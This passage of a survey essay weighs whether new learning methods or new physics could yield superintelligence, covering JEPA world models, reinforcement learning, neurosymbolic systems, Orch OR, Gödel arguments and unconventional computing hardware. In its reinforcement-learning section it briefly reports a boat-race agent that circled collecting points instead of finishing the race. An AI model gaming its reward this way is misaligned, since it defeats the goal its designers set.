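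Greenblatt also drew a different lesson from AlphaZero, which by his rough estimate gained 2 to 4 standard deviations of human Go ability for each tenfold increase in computing power. At that rate, going from a skilled player, 2 standard deviations above the median, to strongly superhuman play, at 7.5, would take about 30 to 300 times as much computing power. In practice he expects only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase when AI reaches the level of top human experts. The same improvement would then take nearly 40,000 times as much, or between four and five years if effective compute grew tenfold a year. He gave a 3% chance that a small team with fewer than 32 H100s would go from an unimpressive system to ASI in under two weeks, before any better-equipped group had built powerful AI.

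Greenblatt suggested that developers could also speed up a brain-like system's progress by adding imitation. Byrnes thinks this would harm the system's learning, because a person who hears a baffling remark asks what it means, and would learn less by automatically repeating it. Greenblatt doubts that LLMs merely repeat, since training on varied computer code improves their performance in many other contexts.

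Another commenter argued from evolution, which searches by small steps and keeps the changes that help. If evolution found the brain's algorithm this way, the algorithm must combine many innovations, perhaps 20, that are each useful individually. Researchers who had found a few of them would have a weak AGI and a lot of work left. Byrnes replied that an incomplete version would do nothing that LLMs can't, so people would still consider it irrelevant. Someone else compared the brain to a steam engine. Engineers developed steam engines gradually from cruder machines, but a person who copied a modern one piece by piece might see nothing move until the last piece was in place. The evolutionary argument is therefore weaker if researchers copy the algorithm from the brain than if they invent one by experiment.

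One critic noted that RWKV, xLSTM, Mamba and Based, all designed as alternatives to the transformer, perform about as well as it does but not substantially better. The critic took this as a sign that the designs share a bottleneck and that most gains come from scale. Someone replied that the bottleneck could equally lie in the approach they have in common. That seems right, because these designs are different layouts for a network that still learns to predict text by gradient descent, so they reveal little about a different way of learning. A commenter who had worked on models of the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, raised a more difficult objection for Byrnes. This commenter wrote that the cortex seems to do roughly what a transformer does, and that LLMs lack the rest of the brain. On this view, AGI would be an LLM with additions.

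The commenters also argued about timing. One saw no compelling reason to expect a much better method within 5 or 10 years if LLMs stalled, since neuroscientists have long studied the brain without finding its algorithm. One reply was that computing has only recently become cheap enough for the right experiments. A training run of 3 × 10^23 operations, perhaps as many as a human brain performs in a lifetime, cost about $200,000 in 2025 and should cost about $30,000 by 2030, so researchers will be able to try many ideas at that scale. But a lifetime may be the wrong comparison, because the brain is also the product of evolution, which involved far more experience. Even the person who made the argument about computing thought that, without LLMs, it should not raise the chance of AGI within ten years above about 25%.

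### How much data people and machines need

Many people who expect a new method point out that humans learn a great deal from little data, an ability researchers call sample efficiency. Transformer gives the example of a learner driver in Florida, who needs 50 hours of supervised driving to qualify for a licence. Waymo's driverless cars have travelled more than 200 million miles, plus billions in simulation. At 30 miles an hour, 50 hours is 1,500 miles, so Waymo's cars have covered over 130,000 times that distance.

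*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, an essay from June 2026, objects that a learner driver has had roughly two decades of "pretraining". Twenty years of 16-hour days come to about 117,000 waking hours. Waymo's 200 million miles, at 30 miles an hour, come to 6.7 million hours, or 57 times as many. Counting all of a person's earlier experience therefore shrinks the gap more than two-thousandfold. This comparison understates the gap, because most of those waking hours had nothing to do with roads and Waymo's simulated miles are left out. The trained drivers are also not equally good.

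The gap for language looks harder to close. Someone who heard or read 30,000 words every day for 20 years would take in about 220 million. Chinchilla, a model from 2022, was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which is roughly a trillion words, or almost 5,000 times as many. But a count of words leaves out everything people learn by looking, touching and acting, and evolution may account for part of the remaining gap, as Amodei suggested.

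It isn't clear that LLMs are closing the gap. Patel (2026), in *The sample efficiency black hole*, suspects that recent progress has come mostly from much wider and better training data, not from learning more from each example. If so, a very capable LLM could still learn slowly from data. But Marblestone suggests that people may be good mainly at learning what matters in the human world. We recognise faces easily, but our inborn biases may not help us predict how a protein folds.

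Better sample efficiency also might not require a new principle. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* proposes training extremely large but otherwise ordinary neural networks on small, diverse, heavily filtered datasets, and making each correction to the connection strengths much bigger than usual. If this proposal worked, it would remove one of the main reasons for wanting to replace deep learning.

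### World models and LeCun's AMI Labs

A world model predicts how a situation will develop, often in response to an action. Yann LeCun wants machines to learn one from video and physical interaction, using a design called the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). An encoder, which is a neural network, turns what the system observes now into a list of numbers that serves as an abstract summary. It does the same for what the system observes later. A second network, the predictor, then tries to work out the later summary from the earlier one. In a simple version, training reduces this error:

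error = ‖P(f(x), a) − f(y)‖²

x is the present observation, y the later one, a the action taken in between, f the encoder and P the predictor. The bars denote the distance between the predicted summary of y and the actual one. Training needs no human labels, because the model's prediction from the earlier part of a video is checked against the later part. A JEPA can omit details from its summary, such as the leaves on a passing tree, that a model predicting pixels would have to account for.

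This freedom would let the encoder give every scene the same summary, so that the predictor was always right but the system learned nothing. Designers therefore need an extra rule that keeps the summaries apart. *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) forces them to spread out in a bell curve that is equally wide in every direction. The system also learns to propose actions, and it chooses among them by predicting the outcome of each with its world model.

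LeWAM succeeded on 89.7% of tasks that involve much physical contact, compared with 28.6% for earlier JEPAs, and it planned 32 times faster. On long tasks the success rate rose from 10.9% to 46.2%. V-JEPA 2, which Meta built while LeCun was there, let a robot move objects it had not seen before. These are advances in controlling robots, but they don't test whether JEPA can do the research, writing and programming that LLMs do. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that preprints from LeCun's circle in May supported JEPA's choice of what to predict but found current models brittle. One weakness is that a robot can meet conditions it never practised in. LeCun and colleagues at New York University have since developed a world model that adjusts to such conditions while it plans, according to NYU CDS's *Ying Wang introduces world model that keeps learning after training* (2026).

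There is also a theoretical argument for JEPA. Backlist's *Why latent prediction can need exponentially less data than token prediction* (2026) describes a paper on data with several levels of hidden structure. In such data, predicting tokens gets harder as the number of levels increases, but predicting summaries does not. How much this helps in practice depends on how closely real video and text resemble the data in the theory.

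LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and founded AMI Labs in Paris. The company raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). In an article on the website of the Singapore Economic Development Board, LeCun said the company already has prototypes with "some level of common sense". Outsiders have had little to check. FutureSearch's *Forecasting AMI Labs, Yann LeCun's Bet Against LLMs* found that by August 2026 the company had produced theory papers but no model that others could download. In September its head of world models, Michael Rabbat, said it was in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026).

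FutureSearch gives a 21% chance that an AMI world model will beat leading LLMs on a recognised benchmark before 2028, though its forecaster admits to believing in LLMs. AMI's leaders describe their aim somewhat differently. In July LeCun was still calling LLMs a dead end (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*), while chief executive Alexandre LeBrun said world models would complement them.

Researchers can pursue world models without adopting LeCun's design. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) describes a world model that is a transformer and improves with more computing power. World Labs, founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, has raised $1 billion. LLMs may also form partial world models without being designed to. In 2022 researchers trained a small GPT on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it the board or the rules, and found that it represented the board internally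 and used that representation to play. But transformers that predicted driving directions in New York almost perfectly had a nonsensical map of the city, with impossible routes. A predictor can evidently do well on familiar questions with a bad model of the world. This supports LeCun's worry but doesn't show that his method will avoid the problem.

### Learning from experience at Ineffable Intelligence

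David Silver wants a system to learn by reinforcement learning alone. One classic method is temporal-difference learning, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto described in the 1980s. The system keeps an estimate V of how much reward it can expect from each situation, and corrects the estimate after every step:

new V(s) = V(s) + k × [r + g × V(s′) − V(s)]

The system was in situation s and is now in s′, r is the reward it received on the way, g sets how much future rewards count, and k sets the size of the correction. Suppose a chess program estimates its chance of winning at 60%, then at 50% after the next move. There is no reward until the game ends, so with g at 1 and k at 0.1, it lowers its estimate for the earlier position from 60% to 59%. Over many games, the final results gradually change the estimates for opening positions too. Neuroscientists later found that the brain's dopamine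 system works in much the same way.

The best evidence for this approach is still AlphaZero, which beat Stockfish, the leading chess program. Chess gave it exact rules, unlimited free practice and a clear result. Without those, even choosing the reward is hard. In an early OpenAI experiment, a system rewarded with points in a boat race drove in circles collecting them and never finished. Practice in simulation also has limits. Sutton and Khurram Javed told Sequoia Capital that the world is massively more complex than any simulator, so a system has to keep correcting what it has learned. If they are right, even long training in simulation could not replace learning in the world.

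Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* that Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised $1.1 billion in April at a $5 billion valuation, the largest seed investment ever made in Europe. Three of its new hires worked with Silver on AlphaStar, which played the video game StarCraft II at a very high level in 2019. AlphaStar is an imperfect precedent because it began by imitating human games. Ineffable has no product, and the case for it rests on what its founders did at DeepMind.

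### Neurosymbolic systems

For much of the twentieth century, most AI researchers wrote down human knowledge as explicit rules. In the 1970s, researchers interviewed doctors and turned their answers into hundreds of if-then rules for diagnosing infections. People could follow these programs' reasoning, but the programs broke easily and missed whatever experts could not put into words. Neurosymbolic AI combines explicit rules or concepts with neural networks. Gary Marcus has long argued that networks need this because they learn patterns from examples but do not reliably apply a rule to unfamiliar cases. A program written to double numbers, by contrast, works on any number.

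Yuan Cao of Unreasonable Labs compares an LLM to a net. More data and parameters make the net denser, he told Transformer, but small holes always remain. He thinks the human mind keeps changing a graph of linked concepts, which is how people came up with ideas such as number and entropy. An LLM's connection strengths are fixed after training, so he doubts that it can produce a truly new idea without such a graph. In his design, the network would still learn from text, but the graph could keep changing afterwards. It is hard to know which new concepts are worth keeping, and a system needs a further signal to do so, such as the result of an experiment.

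Unreasonable Labs raised $13.5 million in March, about an eightieth of what Ineffable raised. In its demonstration, an engineer asked for a 3D-printed sheet that was strong, flexible and light, and the system suggested a layered lattice of scales like a butterfly's wing. The company says the design worked. But when Transformer's journalists gave the same problem to Claude Opus 4.8, an ordinary LLM, it produced a similar design that they thought looked passable. Scientists had also been publishing research on such lattices for decades, so the demonstration is weak evidence that the system can do something LLMs can't.

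### Sutskever's "age of research"

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, helped to start the deep learning boom in 2012 with AlexNet, an image-recognition network. He divides the years since then into an age of research, until 2020, and an age of scaling, from 2020 to 2025. Now that the scale is so large, he says, it is "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". He expects the next large gains to come from ideas, though researchers will still need the computers to test them.

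Sutskever's record gives this view some weight, since he did as much as anyone to show that scaling works. But he offers a judgement about where to look without identifying the missing idea. Scaling also continued to produce gains in 2025, and in 2026 the publication Transformer found little hard evidence that they would stop soon.

His company, Safe Superintelligence (SSI), is named after its goal but has not disclosed its method. Its valuation rose from $5 billion to $32 billion in under a year, according to FutureSearch, which cites SSI as its example of a company that is slow to release anything. Investors are presumably paying for Sutskever's reputation, and perhaps for what they have seen in private.

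### Which of these would still be deep learning

Most of the rivals would keep at least two of the three parts of the present paradigm.

| Approach | Deep neural networks | Gradient descent | Large amounts of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun's JEPA | Yes | Yes | Yes, mainly video and physical interaction |
| Silver's learning from experience | Yes | Yes, if it follows AlphaZero | Yes, but the system generates its own |
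| Neurosymbolic systems | Yes, alongside explicit concepts | For the network | For the network |
| Byrnes's brain-like AGI | Unknown | Unknown | Far less |

LeCun and Silver would replace the LLM but stay within deep learning. A neurosymbolic system could range from an LLM with an extra tool to a program in which a neural network plays a minor part. Nobody outside SSI can tell whether Sutskever's method stays within deep learning, and Byrnes's has not been discovered yet.

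Ineffable and AMI can also use much of what the AI industry has already built. Ineffable will train its "superlearners" on Nvidia GPUs in Google's cloud (Adshead, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*). Nvidia is one of AMI's investors.

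## The view that new physics is needed, or would be enough

LeCun, Silver and Byrnes disagree about how machines should learn, but they all expect that ordinary computers can do it. People who look to physics for superintelligence may mean one of three things. They may think that human thought depends on undiscovered physical laws, so that no present computer can match it. They may think that undiscovered laws would allow far more powerful computers, however the brain works. Or they may only want to build better computers using known laws. Each idea needs its own evidence. A fast optical chip, for instance, is not evidence that brains use unknown physics.

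### The argument from Gödel's theorem

The best-known case for unknown physics in the mind starts from mathematical logic. A formal system is a fixed set of assumptions and rules from which a machine could derive theorems one after another, and it is consistent if it never contradicts itself. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system covering a moderate amount of arithmetic cannot prove some true statement. He showed how to construct a sentence, G, that amounts to "this system cannot prove G". If the system proved G, then G would be false and the system would contradict itself. A consistent system therefore cannot prove G, which makes G true.

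In 1961 the philosopher J.R. Lucas turned this into an argument about minds, set out in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*. Lucas argued that a machine that produces truths of arithmetic follows fixed rules, so it corresponds to some formal system. That system has a sentence G that the machine cannot produce. A person who understands Gödel's proof can see that G is true, and so can do something the machine can't. Adding G to the machine's assumptions doesn't help, because the enlarged machine has a new sentence of the same kind.

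Roger Penrose revived the argument in 1989 and gave a more elaborate version in 1994:

1. Suppose that a formal system F captures all of a mathematician's reasoning.
2. She knows that her reasoning is sound, meaning that it never leads her to a falsehood. So F is sound, and so is F′, which is F plus the assumption that she is F.
3. She therefore knows that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
4. By Gödel's theorem, F′ cannot prove that sentence.
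5. But if she is F, then F′ can reach whatever she has just worked out, including that sentence.
6. This is a contradiction, so no formal system captures her reasoning.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* reports wide consensus that such arguments fail. Gödel showed that G is true if the system is consistent, and a machine can prove that conditional statement just as a person can. To assert G outright, the person must also know that the system is consistent, and it is highly implausible that people can always tell. Gödel's second theorem adds that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. So if people are machines of this kind, they can't prove their own consistency either, and can't get from the conditional statement to G itself.

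Lucas replied that people's contradictions are mistakes, which they drop when they notice them, whereas an inconsistent machine would produce any statement, because every statement follows from a contradiction. But someone could hold contradictory beliefs without ever noticing. Lucas also pointed out that mathematicians have proved the consistency of elementary arithmetic by reasoning from outside it, though he admitted that the outside reasoning has to be consistent too.

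Penrose's version depends on step 2 in the same way. He concedes that mathematicians make errors but says they can separate these from what they regard as "unassailably" true. The computer scientist Drew McDermott found that word too vague, and pointed to Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem, which mathematicians accepted in 1879 and refuted only in 1890. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf had objected in 1967 that a person could be a machine so complicated that nobody could ever write down its Gödel sentence. In *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel’s Theorem*, Krajewski (2020) derived general theorems which imply that the arithmetic Lucas credits to people is inconsistent.

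Gödel concluded more cautiously in 1951 that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine or there are mathematical problems that nobody can ever solve. He believed the first, but for philosophical reasons, and he accepted that his theorems allow either.

Even if Lucas were right, little would follow about superintelligence. He claimed only that a mind is better than any given machine in one respect. An ASI could be unable to prove some Gödel sentences and still outperform every research institute on Earth, and AI systems have already proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. The argument also applies only to machines that never contradict themselves. LLMs often contradict themselves, then find and correct some of their errors, which is much closer to how mathematicians work.

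### From logic to microtubules

Penrose concludes that if understanding isn't computable, the brain must use a physical process that no computer can simulate. Ordinary quantum mechanics doesn't qualify, because a conventional computer can simulate it, although often extremely slowly. So a quantum computer in the brain would not be enough for Penrose unless it also used new physics. *Nontrivial quantum effects in biology*, a 2007 review by sceptical physicists, notes that he needs a new theory of nature, which he hopes will come from uniting quantum mechanics with gravity. Physicists have no generally accepted theory of that kind.

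Penrose's candidate for the new process is the collapse of quantum states. A quantum object can be in a superposition, a combination of two positions at once. Penrose argues that each position curves space and time differently, which makes the combination unstable. It should last for roughly this long:

t = ħ / E

ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, and E is the gravitational energy that comes from the difference between the two arrangements of mass. A larger mass gives a larger E and an earlier collapse. 

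Stuart Hameroff, an anaesthesiologist, suggested that this might happen in the brain's microtubules, hollow cylinders about 24 nanometres across that help cells keep their shape. Their walls consist of 13 columns of a protein called tubulin. In Penrose and Hameroff's theory, orchestrated objective reduction (Orch OR), many tubulin molecules enter a joint superposition and compute together until gravity collapses the superposition, which produces a moment of consciousness. They estimate that a superposition of a billion tubulin molecules would collapse after about half a second. If a tenth of the tubulin in each cell took part, those molecules would be spread across around a thousand neurons.

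The superposition has to survive until then. Any interaction with the surroundings that depends on an object's position will destroy a superposition of positions, a process called decoherence. Builders of quantum computers often cool their devices to near absolute zero to slow decoherence, but the brain is warm, wet and full of moving ions.

The physicist Max Tegmark estimated how long quantum superpositions could last in the brain in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes* (1999). When a neuron fires, about a million sodium ions cross its membrane. If the neuron were both firing and not firing, all those ions would be on both sides of the membrane at once, and a single collision with any of them would end the superposition by revealing which side it was on. Each ion collides about 10^14 times a second, so a million ions collide about 10^20 times a second, and the superposition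 would last about 10^−20 seconds.

| Superposition | What disturbs it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron firing and not firing | Collisions with ions | 10^−20 s |
| Neuron firing and not firing | Collisions with water molecules | 10^−20 s |
| Neuron firing and not firing | Electric pull of nearby ions | 10^−19 s |
| Electrical disturbance in a microtubule | Electric pull of more distant ions | 10^−13 s |

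Neurons take at least a ten-thousandth of a second to fire, and thoughts take between a hundredth of a second and a second. Even the microtubule state would last only about a billionth of the time needed to affect the firing of one neuron. Tegmark adds that an undiscovered long-lived quantum state elsewhere in the brain would not make the theory viable, because it would decohere as soon as it interacted with neurons.

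Hameroff and the physicists Hagan and Tuszyński replied to Tegmark in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*. They agree that neurons are unlikely to be in superpositions of firing and not firing, but say that Orch OR never required this. They also say that Tegmark modelled the wrong thing in microtubules. He considered a superposition of an electrical disturbance in two places at least 24 nanometres apart, while Orch OR needs atomic nuclei to separate only by about their own width, some seven orders of magnitude less. In Tegmark's formula the superposition's lifetime is inversely proportional to the distance, so this change alone would lengthen it from 10^−13 seconds to 10^−6. After further corrections to the electrical forces, they get 10^−5 to 10^−4 seconds. They reach 10^−2 to 10^−1 seconds only by assuming that ordered water and a gel of protein filaments shield the microtubules.

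That is still short of half a second. A state with five billion tubulin molecules would collapse in a tenth of a second, which would fit their most favourable figure, but a larger state is also easier for its surroundings to disturb. Hagan and colleagues expose problems in Tegmark's calculation, including a formula in which quantum states last longer as the temperature rises, but their own calculation depends on several assumptions that all have to hold in living cells. Rosa and Faber, in *Quantum Models of Mind*, dispute parts of both calculations and conclude that Orch OR is incompatible with decoherence, though they do not rule out other quantum effects in the brain. *On the Potential of Microtubules for Scalable Quantum Computation* (2025), a later paper in favour of quantum computing in microtubules, relies on electrical forces inside the microtubule for shielding. It concedes that a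 lifetime of a few hundred femtoseconds, about what Tegmark found, would be too short.

### What experiments have found

Physicists have tested gravitational collapse directly. If collapse is random, it should jostle charged particles, which would give off faint radiation. Donadi, Piscicchia and colleagues (2021), in *Underground test of gravity-related wave function collapse*, looked for this radiation in the Gran Sasso laboratory, where a mountain blocks most cosmic rays. Their measurements ruled out the simplest version of the model. According to Physics World's *Quantum theory of consciousness put in doubt by underground experiment* (2022), a follow-up analysis found Orch OR "highly implausible" if collapse works as that version describes. *Have underground radiation measurements refuted the Orch OR theory?* (2023) objects that the measurements refute a variant Penrose and Hameroff never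 held. The objection seems fair, but it means the experiment can't confirm their version either.

On his University of Arizona website, Hameroff says that Orch OR would fail if microtubules showed no quantum effects, or if anaesthetics did not dampen them. Some results fit this. Energy from absorbed light can hop between certain parts of tubulin, and researchers have found that it travels less far when an anaesthetic is present. *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning* cites a fall from 6.6 nanometres to 5.6 with etomidate and 5.8 with isoflurane. But a pair of joined tubulin proteins is about 8 nanometres long, so even without an anaesthetic the energy doesn't cross one pair, while Orch OR needs a joint state across about a billion pairs.

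Michael Wiest, a neuroscientist at Wellesley College, and his students gave rats a drug that binds to microtubules. The rats took longer to go under anaesthesia, Wellesley Magazine reports. *Quantum theories of consciousness*, a critical review, treats this result as initial support and says that others have broadly replicated it. But it also sets a harder test: more potent anaesthetics should dampen quantum signals in microtubules more strongly. So far only computer models have shown that pattern.

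These experiments suggest that microtubules matter in anaesthesia, but they don't show that the reason is quantum. Microtubules also do ordinary work in cells, so a drug that alters them could change a neuron's behaviour in many ways. Anaesthetics even stop single-celled organisms from moving, and those have microtubules but no neurons. Wiest (2025), in *A quantum microtubule substrate of consciousness is experimentally supported*, goes further and cites what he considers direct evidence of a large quantum state in the living human brain. Another sympathetic paper, *Dimensional convergence at the nanoscale*, argues that the indirect evidence now justifies measuring quantum coherence in microtubules directly, which suggests that the most important measurement has not yet been made.

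A positive result would also leave most of Penrose's case unproven. Quantum states in microtubules might have nothing to do with thought. Even if they contribute to thought, the process might be computable, or a computer might reach the same ability by another route. Orch OR is mainly a theory of consciousness, whereas an ASI by definition only has to do cognitive work well. If brains do use a non-computable process, engineers might eventually build devices that use it too.

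### What stronger physics would buy

Computer scientists have worked out what computers could do under some hypothetical laws of physics. Their yardstick is often NP-complete problems, a large family whose solutions are easy to check but apparently hard to find.

Daniel Abrams and Seth Lloyd considered a small change to quantum mechanics in *Nonlinear quantum mechanics implies polynomial-time solution for NP-complete and #P problems*. Scott Aaronson, a theorist of quantum computing, explains their method in *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality*. Suppose a formula has 100 yes-or-no variables, and the problem is to find out whether any of the 2^100 settings makes it true. A quantum computer can evaluate the formula for all the settings in superposition and condense the result into a single quantum bit. If no setting works, the bit is in state 0. If one does, the bit's state differs from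 0 by about one part in 10^30, which is far too little to detect.

In ordinary quantum mechanics, no operation can increase the difference between two such similar states, because the equations are linear. A nonlinear operation could double the difference each time, making it large enough to measure after about 100 doublings. But it would also double any error, and Aaronson points out in *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality* that nobody has shown the method would work on an imperfect machine. Most nonlinear versions of quantum mechanics would also allow signals faster than light, and experiments around 1990 found no nonlinearity.

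Time travel would be more powerful still. A closed timelike curve is a path through space and time that leads back to its own past. The physicist David Deutsch proposed that histories on such a path must be consistent, meaning that whatever comes out must match what went in. *Closed Timelike Curves Make Quantum and Classical Computing Equivalent* (Aaronson and Watrous, 2008) shows how to exploit this rule. Suppose a machine receives a number from 0 to 7. If the number solves some problem, the machine returns it unchanged; otherwise it adds 1 (with 7 going back to 0). If only 5 is a solution, and the machine's output is sent back in time to become its input, then the input must be 5. An input of 3, for example, would come out as 4, which is inconsistent. The same method would find a solution among 2^100 numbers, still with a single run of the machine.

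Aaronson and Watrous prove that such a computer could efficiently solve exactly the problems in PSPACE, the class of problems that a conventional computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it took. PSPACE includes the NP-complete problems and others that are probably harder, such as determining whether White can force a win in Go within a certain number of moves on a board of any size. Quantum and classical computers with access to time travel would be equally powerful.

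Machines like these would transform AI research. They could find proofs, the best moves in games, and the shortest program, up to a given size, that reproduces a set of data. But someone would still have to state each task as a problem with a checkable answer, which is hard for tasks like writing a novel or running a mission to Mars. Reinforcement learning has the same difficulty. So even this physics would not automatically produce an ASI, though it would probably make one much easier to build.

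Aaronson thinks such power is evidence against any physics that would provide it. Proposals of this kind keep failing, for informative reasons. Someone could leave a computer running on Earth and travel at nearly the speed of light, so that a million years passed at home during one year on board. But the ship would need a million times its energy at rest, and each doubling of the computer's time would double the energy needed. If a machine's first step took a second and each later step took half as long as the one before, the machine would reach the shortest meaningful time in physics in fewer than 150 steps. A computer that stored numbers with infinite precision would violate limits on how much information a region of space can hold.

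Aaronson also tested one proposal himself. According to computer-science folklore, soap film between two glass plates will form the shortest network that joins a set of pegs, which is hard to compute in general. In his test, the film usually formed the shortest network with three or four pegs, but with more pegs it often formed a longer one, and sometimes it failed to connect them all.

Based on such cases, he suggests treating the hardness of NP-complete problems as a physical principle, like the impossibility of perpetual motion. If that is right, physicists should doubt any theory that would make those problems easy. He grants that experiments must settle the question, and nobody has proved that the problems are hard even for ordinary computers. Still, by his reasoning, anyone who claims to have found physics of this kind needs strong evidence. They could easily provide it by publishing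 solutions to famous hard puzzles, without revealing how their machine worked.

### Quantum computers as they are

The quantum computers that engineers are building use only known physics. They can factor large numbers exponentially faster than any known conventional method, but searching and learning are different. In 1996 Lov Grover found a quantum algorithm that searches N unsorted items in about √N steps. Aaronson recalls that other researchers had already proved that no quantum algorithm can do better unless it exploits some structure in the problem. Grover's algorithm can search a trillion items in about a million steps instead of up to a trillion. But if each quantum step took a million times as long as a digital one, the quantum computer would be no faster, and quantum steps are much slower because the hardware has to keep correcting errors.

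For a time, machine learning seemed to offer larger gains. In 2016 Iordanis Kerenidis and Anupam Prakash published a quantum algorithm for recommending films or products that appeared exponentially faster than any classical one. Two years later Ewin Tang, an 18-year-old undergraduate supervised by Aaronson, tried to prove that no classical algorithm could match it and instead found one that did. The quantum algorithm relied on data stored in a special way. Tang noticed that the same storage lets an ordinary computer pick entries at random, with large ones more likely, and that a small sample is enough if a few underlying tastes explain most people's preferences. She and others later found classical algorithms that removed several similar speedups, such as one for finding the main patterns in a dataset. Her algorithms are often slow in practice, but they show that part of the apparent quantum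 advantage came from how the data were stored.

Quantum computers have a clear advantage in simulating other quantum systems. In October 2025 Google reported a calculation of this type that ran about 13,000 times faster on its Willow chip than the best known method would on a leading supercomputer. Such calculations could help chemists and materials scientists, but they don't make a neural network learn faster.

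### Chips that compute with light, noise or spikes

Some engineers want to run neural networks on hardware that suits them better than digital chips, such as optical chips, which do arithmetic with light. In April 2025 the company Lightmatter described one in *Nature* that ran standard networks for recognising images, processing text and playing Atari games nearly as accurately as digital hardware. It did 65.5 trillion operations a second on about 80 watts, or 0.8 trillion per joule of energy. Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022, does about 1.4 trillion per joule. The two chips don't do identical arithmetic, but the comparison suggests that optical chips had caught up with older electronic chips but not overtaken them.

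Thermodynamic chips compute with random electrical noise. The company Normal Computing built a circuit board with eight connected cells whose voltages fluctuate, and published results in 2025. The engineers set the connections to represent a matrix (a table of numbers) and let the circuit settle. The way the voltages fluctuate together gives the inverse of that matrix, which a digital chip would compute step by step. Another company, Extropic, said in October 2025 that chips of this kind could generate simple images using about 10,000 times less energy than a GPU. That figure came from an analysis of a design, and the images were small pictures of clothing.

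Neuromorphic chips imitate neurons, which stay quiet most of the time and communicate in brief spikes. In 2025 researchers ran a language model on Intel's Loihi 2 chip and reported up to three times the speed of a transformer on a small GPU, with half the energy. The model had 370 million parameters, while Chinchilla, a 2022 language model, had almost 190 times as many. The researchers also had to redesign the model to avoid most multiplication, so part of the gain came from the algorithm.

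If chips like these worked at full scale, they would lower the cost of AI, perhaps greatly. Effective compute would grow faster, but what a network learns and how it learns would not change unless researchers found a learning method that only such hardware could run well.

### How much room known physics leaves

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, worked out the minimum energy that a computer must turn into heat when it erases one bit of information:

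energy = k × T × ln 2

k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, the limit is 1.38 × 10^−23 × 300 × 0.693, or 2.9 × 10^−21 joules. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, which is 20 joules a second. At the Landauer limit, 20 watts would pay for about 7 × 10^21 erasures every second.

Nobody knows how much computation the brain does. In a 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith surveyed several ways of estimating it and arrived at a range of 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second. He thought 10^15 would more likely than not be enough to do what the brain does.

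| System | Operations a second | Power | Energy per operation | Multiple of the limit for one bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain, low estimate | 10^13 | 20 W | 2 × 10^−12 J | 700 million |
| Brain, middle estimate | 10^15 | 20 W | 2 × 10^−14 J | 7 million |
| Brain, high estimate | 10^17 | 20 W | 2 × 10^−16 J | 70,000 |
| Nvidia H100 (2022) | 10^15 | 700 W | 7 × 10^−13 J | 240 million |
| Nvidia B200 (2024) | 2.25 × 10^15 | 1,000 W | 4.4 × 10^−13 J | 155 million |

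The last column overstates the waste, because one operation on 16-bit numbers erases many bits. But even if each operation erased a thousand bits, the B200 would use 155,000 times the minimum energy. Landauer's limit also applies only to erasing information, so a computer that never erased any could in principle go below it. Known physics therefore leaves room for enormous improvement, though engineers may not be able to achieve most of it.

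The brain is about 35 times as efficient as an H100 on the middle estimate, but already less efficient on the low one. A 35-fold gain would be valuable, but it amounts to about a year and a half of progress at the tenfold yearly growth in effective compute that Genewein and colleagues estimate. The brain's low power consumption is therefore weak evidence that it uses physics we don't understand.

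### Ideas from physics inside deep learning

Physics has already contributed to AI, mostly by supplying mathematics. In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield described a network of units that, like the atoms in a magnet, each point up (+1) or down (−1). He gave every state of the network an energy:

energy = −(sum over all pairs of w × s × s′)

s and s′ are the states of two units, and w is the strength of the connection between them. To store a pattern, the network gets positive connections between units that agree in it and negative ones between units that differ. Take three units and the pattern +1, −1, +1. The connection between the first and third is then +1 and the other two are −1. If the network starts from a damaged copy, +1, +1, +1, its energy is 1. Flipping the middle unit lowers it to −3, and no further flip lowers it again, so the network has recovered the pattern. Hopfield showed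 in this way how a memory could be a low point in an energy landscape. Researchers later found that a modern version of his update rule closely matches the way a transformer compares different parts of a text.

Geoffrey Hinton, Terrence Sejnowski and David Ackley added randomness in the Boltzmann machine in the mid-1980s. Its units flip at random, and the network visits each state with a probability proportional to e^(−energy/T), the formula Ludwig Boltzmann used for gases in the nineteenth century. Some units are hidden, which means they don't represent any part of the data directly but can come to represent patterns in it. The network learns by comparing how often two units agree when it is given real data with how often they agree when it runs freely, and it adjusts their connection to reduce the difference. Full Boltzmann machines were too slow for most purposes. A simpler version helped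 Hinton train networks with many layers in 2006, when few others could, but researchers soon found they could train such networks without it. Hopfield and Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics.

Diffusion models have had more lasting use, and many image and video generators are built on them. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues proposed them in 2015, borrowing from the physics of how a drop of ink spreads through water. A program repeatedly adds a little random noise to a picture until only noise is left, and a neural network learns to undo each small step. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly. Learning many small reversals turned out to be much easier than learning to produce a whole image at once.

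All these ideas came from physics that was already well established, and they run on ordinary computers. Diffusion models still use deep neural networks and gradient descent. A future idea from physics could matter more, but its discoverer could probably test it on a rented GPU.

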